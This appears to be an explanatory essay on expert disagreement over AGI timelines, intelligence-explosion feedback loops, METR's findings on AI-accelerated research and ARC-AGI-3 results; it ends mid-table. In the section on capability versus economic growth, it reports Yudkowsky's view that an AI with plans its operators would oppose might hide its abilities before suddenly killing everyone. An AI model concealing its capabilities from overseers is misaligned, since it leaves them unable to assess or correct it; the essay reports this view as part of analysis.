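Wiblin thinks something important happened in December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 began completing substantial programming projects on its own. Sceptics had said that agents wouldn't be useful until they could keep learning on the job, or until researchers found a better architecture. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on any of these supposed obstacles. More data and computing power had made each step more reliable, until long chains of steps usually worked. This is good evidence against the claim that useful programming agents would need a breakthrough. It is weaker evidence about other work, because companies had made programming their first priority, and they tend to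 make large gains on any narrow skill they concentrate on.

The other striking evidence is revenue growth. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 8,400% over five and a half months, and that if this continued, its revenue would match world GDP in early 2028. Nobody expects that, and the example shows the risk of extending any steep curve, including METR's. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless argued that sceptics could no longer dismiss short or medium timelines as speculation. It conceded that technical obstacles or political intervention could delay AI, but called betting on a break in the trend "hardly a conservative position".

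In a May 2026 reply to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Yarrow Bouchard objected that you would also expect growing revenue from an investment bubble, or from useful narrow products that won't lead to AGI. Another objection was that the piece's new evidence amounted to revenue and the METR graph.

Wiblin partly answers the bubble explanation by noting that Anthropic probably charges more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt, and that the price of renting a four-year-old AI chip has risen by half since December 2025, although newer chips are much better. Customers evidently find the systems valuable. But that doesn't answer the point about narrow products. The revenue is far more probable if AI is useful than if it is a toy, but it isn't necessarily much more probable if AGI arrives in 2030 than if it arrives in 2050, since a very good programming tool would earn a lot of money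 in either case.

The post is right that we can reasonably ask sceptics who predict a break in METR's trend why it should come soon. But a sceptic who expects programming ability to keep growing, and doubts only that other abilities will follow, isn't predicting such a break.

### What would move both sides?

Some results would have a likelihood ratio much higher than 1.5. Wiblin describes several tests of AI on messy work, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The AIs have struggled so far. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that an AI has a 60% chance of running such a business well for a year by the end of 2028 if the scaling view is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. On these illustrative figures, success would have a likelihood ratio of 12. It would raise Ben's probability for the scaling view from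 10% to 57%, more than five results at 1.5 would.

Failure would be weaker evidence. Its probability is 40% if the scaling view is true and 95% if it is false, so it would lower Ana's confidence in that view from 80% to about 63%. She should lose more confidence if METR could measure longer horizons and found that horizons had not grown for two years, while companies kept adding computing power as fast as before. If she gave that result a 5% chance under the scaling view and a 40% chance otherwise, her confidence would fall from 80% to 33%.

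These examples work only because Ana and Ben agree on the probabilities beforehand. If Ben waits until the café makes a profit to state his, he can say that running a café turned out to be easier than he thought. Ana can similarly find excuses for a stalled trend.

Some of the most prominent predictions would settle very little if they failed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will have clearly failed by mid-2027. But it also predicts impressive systems by early 2027, which might roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies. Neither someone with that view nor someone who expects AGI in 2050 would be surprised if Anthropic missed its date. If Ana had given AGI a 15% chance of arriving by early 2027 and Ben had given it 1%, its absence would favour Ben's view over Ana's by only 99 to 85,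 or about 1.2 to 1.

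## Why do experts disagree about how fast capability would then grow?

Even if Ana and Ben agreed that AGI would arrive in 2035, they could disagree about 2036. Ana might expect AI to make decades of progress that year, while Ben expects about as much as in 2034. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast AI would advance on a blog in 2008, and Scott Alexander recounts the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did, with many people gradually improving many technologies. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built something like a human mind, AI would far surpass human intelligence within a few hours to a few years.

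Yudkowsky later explained why he distrusted forecasts based on past trends. Human engineers used to double the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months, and he saw no reason why engineers who thought a million times as fast would still need 18 months. They would have to wait for factories and experiments, so progress would speed up by much less than a million times, and a good part of today's dispute is about the size of that speedup.

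In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI takeoff would probably be gradual. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows by just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than current growth. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

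Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would matter much. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the environment. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could add a great deal. He thought AI companies were less likely to leave such a large gain undiscovered, because they are always looking for useful abilities.

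Christiano's answer weakens the chimpanzee example, but it doesn't prove that AI will progress smoothly. Yudkowsky also drew comparisons with nuclear weapons and Bitcoin, and Christiano with ships and chess programs. Alexander complains that with so many comparisons available, you can get whatever result you want. Davidson's priors for AGI had the same problem, since they depended heavily on the choice of reference class.

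### Growth in capability and growth in the economy

Christiano's test measures economic output, but Yudkowsky was mostly talking about capability. He expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. On this view, capability could grow explosively while economic statistics looked normal, because governments might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars worked, and an AI with plans its operators would oppose might hide what it could do.

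Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu held nearly the opposite combination of views when they spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. They expected explosive economic growth but thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He expected smarter AI to be one of many changes behind faster growth.

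Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff needs to say what will grow. In a model separate from his priors, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, his median was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years. This is a forecast of capability, so it could be right even if world output took decades to double.

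Capability can also grow unevenly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising the code that trains AI, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. If AI improved very quickly at the narrow abilities but slowly at the broad ones, both those who predicted fast growth and those who predicted slow growth could claim to have been right.

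### How the feedback loop works

The current dispute is mostly about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can use a better AI to develop its successor almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

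Let S stand for how much useful work AI software gets out of a fixed amount of hardware. Once AI does all the research, doubling S doubles the research effort that the same chips can supply. Suppose that doubling research effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2ᵃ. But the easiest improvements get used up first, so suppose that doubling S also divides the speed by 2ᵇ. Putting the two together gives

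growth rate of S ∝ S^(a − b)

Here a measures the returns to research effort, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if a/b is greater than 1, and more time if it is less than 1. The table shows three illustrative cases in which the first doubling takes three months.

| a | b | a/b | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
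|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 months | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.3 months | 7.6 months | 50 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. Even in the last row, where progress keeps slowing, that takes only a little over four years. Someone who thinks progress will keep slowing may therefore still expect rapid change, if the first doubling is quick enough.

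The ratio a/b determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. If a were 0.06 and b were 0.05, the ratio would still be 1.2, but ten doublings would take 29 months, hardly less than without acceleration.

Taken literally, the equation also implies that in the first row S would double infinitely many times within 45 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth is possible only if the time taken by each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. It also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can currently take three months or more, so companies would have to find ways to improve AI without a new training run each time.

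### How well do we know a/b?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson made an influential case for strong feedback. They considered AI systems that could do everything from choosing research questions to testing new models. Human researchers have kept improving AI software despite diminishing returns, and these systems would add far more researchers. Such companies as the leading AI developers now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that the hardware of just one could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

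They also cite a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that estimated a/b from historical data. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The first row of our table also uses a ratio of 1.2, but there a tenfold speed-up would take more than three years, so their result depends on other assumptions too.

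The historical estimates are fragile because it is hard to say how much research effort went into past progress. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find. In that case

a/b = log(yearly growth factor of software) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of research effort)

By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, AI software became 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times as efficient each year. If research effort doubled every year, a/b was about 1.35, and the loop would accelerate after full automation. If effort tripled every year, a/b was about 0.85, and the loop would slow down. These growth rates for effort are illustrative, but they are close enough that the result could depend on how we measure effort, such as whether we count only researchers or also include the computing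 power they used for experiments, which has grown at a different rate.

Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the matter either. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research, which suggests that b is well above zero. But people do the research in those fields, so this evidence doesn't cover the case where the product does the research.

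AI companies could narrow the range of estimates by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that research effort matters most. In the 2025 interview, Besiroglu said that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) in about a decade. Over that time, AI had gained roughly one major new ability for every three orders of magnitude. He thought companies could add only three or four more before data centres and chip factories took up a substantial share of world output. If new abilities depend on this growth, millions of AI researchers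 sharing a fixed stock of chips might be unable to test most of their ideas.

Research effort and computing power grew together over that decade, so the record is compatible with either explanation. Chan and colleagues argue that the limited data suggest a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments may have to grow this way because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. But researchers can already predict some results from much smaller models, and AI systems doing research might get better at it. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle this.

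Suppose AI does 80% of the work of research a hundred times as fast, but the other 20%, perhaps waiting for experiments, takes as long as ever. Research then goes only about 4.8 times as fast overall. If researchers cut the slow part to 5% of the original total time, research would go about 17 times as fast. Believers in strong feedback expect AI to keep shrinking the slow part, for instance by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, while sceptics expect some of it to remain. Both can be right that AI is enormously fast at most tasks and still differ by a large factor about the speed of research as a whole.

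Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks. But that model covers both hardware and software research, so it is weaker support for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI can make its own training data in mathematics and programming, where computers can check its answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new methods before it learns as much from each example as people do. If the argument is right, progress will most likely be fast in abilities that a computer can check and slower in the rest. AI research might fall into the first group, since a company can measure whether a change makes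 training more efficient.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Until 2026, AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to observe the feedback loop. In September of that year, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. From engineers' reported gains, they estimated that the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The figure was rising, but the loop was not yet strong enough to accelerate progress on its own.

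Chan and colleagues agreed later the same month that AI had not reached the threshold, but thought newer systems were probably approaching it. The paper's many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so we shouldn't count the paper as independent confirmation of Forethought's case.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. These two estimates of the same shortfall differ by a factor of at least three, and that gap is a better guide to the state of the evidence than either estimate.

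Naam's most persuasive evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. OpenAI's models completed, without help, 86% of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, whereas METR estimated that an early-2026 model had the same success rate on three-hour tasks. The tasks were different, as he admits, but the gap suggests that real research is much harder for AI than METR's tests. An AI that needs human help several times a day can still save researchers a lot of time, so this is stronger evidence against imminent full automation than against large gains from assistance.

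The laboratories' other figures need careful reading. Anthropic reported that the share of research work that Claude "leads" rose to 26% by August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed autonomously under high-level human supervision. Naam points out that Anthropic's graph shows no research tasks completed with full autonomy. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave different impressions. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that coding agent use among the heaviest-using 10% of its researchers rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. This shows how much those researchers rely on AI, but not how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result.

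METR tried to measure that result directly. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The main finding, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

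This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because the polls were informal and people answered them without much thought, and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. METR (2026) had already warned, in a May review of an Anthropic risk report, that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

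But outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said publishing it would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know by how much. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

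Doubled speed also doesn't show that a/b is greater than 1. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes fast progress from progress that amplifies itself. Better tools can make research more productive without making each improvement lead to a bigger one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but compute may still have been growing. Anthropic could have doubled its speed while its computing power was growing, and could still slow down if its supply of chips were fixed.

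METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it said it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Its findings should still shift the views of people who had expected AI to contribute little. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who had always expected AI to help a lot before progress hit a bottleneck have less reason to change their minds.

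### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo differed in November 2026

Three weeks after METR's report, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed takeoff in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, said they differed mainly in their belief in a software-only explosion, a feedback loop that might produce ten years of progress in six months with a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data. He gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within the next three years because he thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

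Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. He expected a large acceleration to follow, though he wasn't certain of it, and thought that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel says both men thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to require serious planning. In odds, though, Kokotajlo's 50% is four times as high as the top of Erdil's range, 20%, and nine times as high as the bottom, 10%. To come down to 20%, Kokotajlo would need evidence at least four times as likely if no such explosion is coming as if one is.

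Some of that gap may have little to do with takeoff speed. For an explosion to happen within three years, AI must automate AI research in time, and progress must then accelerate enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that one person thinks timely automation has an 80% chance and that, if it happens, the acceleration has a 70% chance. That gives a 56% chance of an explosion. Someone who gives 40% to each gets 16%. These two people disagree about when automation will arrive as well as what it will lead to, but their final numbers look like a disagreement about explosions alone. To find out how far Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about takeoff itself, we would need to ask them both how likely an explosion is if AI has fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

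## Why do experts disagree about which algorithms produce an agent?

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's answers would depend partly on what kind of system had automated the research. An AI that could only speed up familiar kinds of experiment would hit bottlenecks sooner than one that could devise a better approach to AI. The second would need to be an agent in a demanding sense, able to pursue goals over long periods and in unfamiliar situations, and to learn as it goes.

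Given a vague assignment and a month, a new employee can find out what her employer wants, make a plan and change it when something goes wrong. A chess program can pursue a goal, but only on a chessboard. A language model may store far more knowledge than the employee has and still lose track of the assignment after a day. Experts disagree about what the model lacks, and some think scaling up current methods would be enough.

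### A compact method or a large collection?

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence rests on a fairly compact method, which evolution produced and engineers could discover. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, which left little time for many new brain parts to evolve. Humans can also learn law and programming, which are too recent for the brain to have evolved parts specifically for them. On this account, evolution must have produced a general way of modelling the world and searching for actions that bring about a chosen result.

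In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether an AI could have great scientific ability without being much of an agent. Ngo thought it might do excellent research while having few goals of its own. Yudkowsky thought that solving a very hard problem requires searching through many possible plans for one that works, and that this search is the core of agency. If he is right, a sufficiently good problem-solver would be an agent even if nobody designed it to be one.

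Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, reaches a similar view from neuroscience. He thinks much of the human brain, including the cortex, runs a general learning algorithm that starts with little knowledge, while older parts of the brain supply the drives that give it goals. His best evidence is that people invented language, mathematics and industry with no earlier civilisation to copy. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends the old idea of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (August 2025), he argued that language models would plateau. He still described brain-like AGI as hypothetical when he revised his introduction to the subject in June 2026.

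Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks a mind gets its power mainly from a large stock of knowledge, skills and specialised tools. No single part matters much, and people improve the whole by adding and refining parts, much as they improve an economy. He attributes our lead over chimpanzees largely to culture. Once our ancestors could copy each other reliably, useful knowledge built up over generations, and a person who grew up alone would have hardly any of it.

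Language models provide some evidence for both views. One simple training method produced ability in almost every subject, which fits Yudkowsky's account better than Hanson's. But the method worked only after companies had trained models on a large part of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

### Extending current methods

People who hold the scaling view don't need to know how the brain works, because they think training can find the necessary algorithms. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, explained how this might happen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025 with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Demski described three kinds of training, each with a higher ceiling than the last:

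- A model that learns to predict human text can do, at best, what people can produce a lot of examples of.
- A model that learns from human ratings can do, at best, what people can recognise as good.
- A model that practises on problems with checkable answers can go beyond both. It tries many chains of reasoning, and training strengthens the ones that led to correct answers.

OpenAI brought in the second method with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the third with its reasoning models in September 2024. Demski took this as a sign that companies would find another method when the current one stopped producing gains. Tools and stored notes let a trained model keep working on one task for longer.

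The best evidence for the scaling view is how much these methods have already achieved. For example, programming agents arrived in late 2025 without the breakthrough that sceptics had said they would need. In a 2026 interview reported by R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He described an engineer who couldn't get one model to do difficult systems programming, then gave the next model a design document, and it did the whole job. But Brockman also admitted that AI still struggles with some very basic tasks, and critics of the scaling view think those failures have a common cause.

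### What the sceptics want to add

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks an agent needs a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action. He wants AI to learn one largely from video and other sensory data, and then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from what people have said, whereas an agent should learn continually from the consequences of its own actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. He favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

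The sceptics agree that language models are missing something, but they agree much less about what it is. According to R&D World, Sutton wrote to Marcus to praise him for pointing out the models' limitations "again and again", but the two would build very different machines. *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's best-known essay, argues that general methods with plenty of computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, an argument that fits poorly with Marcus's hybrids.

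Marcus's best evidence is that language models make mistakes no person would make, such as failing to label the parts of an elephant. After putting Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, Scott Alexander suggested in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that people don't have neat world models either, but messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If he is right, a model's silly mistakes show that its approximation is poor, and more training might improve it.

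Most researchers who answered a survey published in March 2025 sided with the sceptics. The survey appeared in a report on the *Future of AI Research* by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. More than 60% thought human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% working in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

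When the report came out, reasoning models were about six months old and programming agents weren't yet much use. In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, the closest thing to a repeat, 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental discovery. That looks like a shift towards the scaling view, but the two polls asked different people different questions, so opinion may not have shifted. The 76% is best treated as a record of what a mostly academic group thought before the strongest evidence for scaling appeared.

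### Is agency harder than reasoning?

Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett discussed this in a 2025 podcast for Epoch. Barnett expected AI that could transform the economy to arrive in about 10 to 15 years. Erdil gave a median of about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job. Both were impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, but they agreed that most jobs depend on abilities people hardly notice because nearly everybody has them.

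Erdil thought those abilities would also be the hardest to build. He argued from chess, where a computer needed about 100,000 times as much computing power, counting software improvements as extra power, to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so such a wide gap between players suggests that evolution never optimised us for chess. By contrast, nearly everyone can carry out a simple plan and adapt when it fails, which suggests that evolution optimised us heavily for this ability and that engineers may need a long time to match it. Erdil admitted that the rule has exceptions.

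He also described a puzzle in which an AI has to find a password in one of 16 numbered files and pays a dollar for every command. The AI knows that if a file is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Reasoning models that could solve hard mathematical problems opened files at random until they found the password.

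Barnett replied that AI kept overcoming obstacles like this. It had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and was starting to master mathematics. If only three or four such areas remained, AGI might be 10 to 15 years away. Erdil pointed out that computing power couldn't keep growing as fast as it had during that period. He also thought people had always believed that only one or two things were missing. Answering LeCun's questions about what happens when you move one object on top of another once seemed to be the main obstacle, but models learned to answer them and the economy didn't change much.

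Erdil's argument from evolution is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether agency will take five or 50 years longer than mathematics. He said that rapid improvement on a test of agency he trusted would change his mind. He would be especially impressed if models became competent at unfamiliar games for which they had never seen a walkthrough.

### How many ideas are missing?

Demski gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would produce it by then. Their odds differed by a factor of at least 36, although they had discussed the subject for years and agreed on many weaknesses of current models.

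Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that a computer won't contain them by accident. Evolution found these ideas through an enormous search. He saw no strong evidence that researchers had found most of them, so he spread his probability for the arrival of general intelligence over many decades. He was particularly struck that language models don't form concepts as children do. A child works out for herself what a chair is and later learns the word for it, whereas a model gets the concept from people who already have it.

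Demski thought models could do a little of this. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen said the model had merely attached a new label to ideas it already had. The experiment couldn't settle their disagreement because the two men differed on what would count as a new idea.

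An onlooker compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole, since he kept suggesting fixes for one weakness after another. Demski answered that AI companies can miss, because they can always try again. He also thought that AI could speed up research without every human ability, and that researchers would have more time for new ideas once AI took over their routine work. Benson-Tilsen doubted that the extra time would help much, because most people never have an idea of the necessary kind and he thought the companies weren't looking for one.

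The disagreement depends largely on whether a model can learn human thinking from what people write. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts, so the papers don't show a model how they made their discoveries. This is a good objection to training on text alone. It is weaker against training on problems whose answers a computer can check, because the model makes its own false starts and learns which ones to abandon. But many important problems can't be checked this way.

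Both men had agreed that models did badly at original work, but by July 2026 that was much harder to maintain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Benson-Tilsen had already argued, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, that when AI does something impressive, we should raise our opinion of the AI but also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we thought. The second conclusion is often right, as it was for chess. But if he drew it every time, no achievement short of AGI could count for much against his view.

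### One test, several victories

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the test that Erdil asked for. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that people solved all 135 environments. For each level that an AI completes, the score at the launch in March 2026 was

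(human's number of actions ÷ AI's number of actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The best model at launch scored 0.37%, or 0.5% for the leader after ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, revised its figures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives one reason for such low scores, which is that a model could understand what a single action did and still have the wrong idea of the game.

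In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. It would have received about the same score if it had completed every level using 26% more actions than the human benchmark on each. With a second harness, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels with the second harness.

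Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* reports that Brockman declared the test "saturated". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced three days later that AGI had arrived, and Marcus complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. But Marcus also saw Astra as a success for his own side. Gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a post in which he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was creating and using symbolic world models.

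He was referring to Astra's notes. While playing, Astra invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned to make. This supports Marcus's claim that an agent needs something like a symbolic model of the world. But he had also doubted that scaling up language models would produce one, and the public evidence counts against that doubt, because Astra apparently developed its notation without anyone designing it. Outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI trained Astra, though, so they can't rule out that some new method was responsible.

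TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* took a third view, giving the harness much of the credit. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, well above its best score on the standard one. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, says in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its own harness raised an older model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. So memory and tools clearly matter. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, and OpenAI says the same two memory features only tripled Sol's score. Astra was therefore a large improvement on Sol even with the standard harness.

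The second harness also contained no instructions for particular games. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness had scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't. General memory features are much closer than that harness to what people mean by an agent. Whether adding them counts as engineering or as a new algorithm depends partly on definitions, and the two sides have good reason to choose different ones.

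ARC Prize did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI. Lukas Donkers, who worked on the games, had already said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that failure would rule out AGI but success wouldn't prove it. François Chollet, who created the series, had said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve. That prediction failed within six months, which is strong evidence against the view that current systems can't learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations.

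The games are weaker evidence about month-long work because they are short, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal, unlike the employee's vague assignment. After Astra's release, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for fully automated AI research. We can't tell how far his view had moved, or whether the games affected it, because his earlier and seemingly much later forecast of 30 years was for remote jobs.

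### Why observation settles so little

Time will eventually settle the disagreement about arrival dates, and people can measure the speed of progress after AGI arrives, but experts could still disagree about algorithms. Two very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour on every test so far and different behaviour on the next one, so observing what an AI does may not reveal which algorithm it uses. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but to find the essential ingredient of agency there, they would need to know what it looks like.

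We also have only one example of a general agent to compare AI with. Nobody knows how the human brain produces general agency, so Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Hanson can each cite it to support a different account. Because evolution produced human intelligence only once, we can't check which steps were necessary.

The two sides' positions also change as AI changes. "Current methods" meant text prediction in 2021, and by 2026 it included reinforcement learning, tools and stored reasoning. If AGI arrives after ten more changes of that size, believers in scaling will say that companies extended what worked, and their opponents will say that ten new ideas were needed. To avoid that dispute, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on which changes count as new ideas.

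Some narrower questions are easier to answer, such as how much data a model needs to learn something. Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a child hears. The best of these models had reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Demski saw this as a sign that companies could make their models learn from far less data. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Both were right, but a model that learned as much as a ten-year-old from the same amount of language would remove one of the main arguments for a missing algorithm.

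### From algorithms to dates and takeoff

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that there is a 70% chance of AGI by 2035 if the scaling view is true and a 15% chance if it is false. Ana gives the scaling view 80%, so her overall probability is 59% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 15%). Ben gives it 10%, so his is about 21%. The 38-percentage-point gap between their forecasts comes entirely from their disagreement about algorithms.

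The accounts also imply different kinds of takeoff, as this rough guide shows.

| What agents need | When AGI is likely to arrive | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
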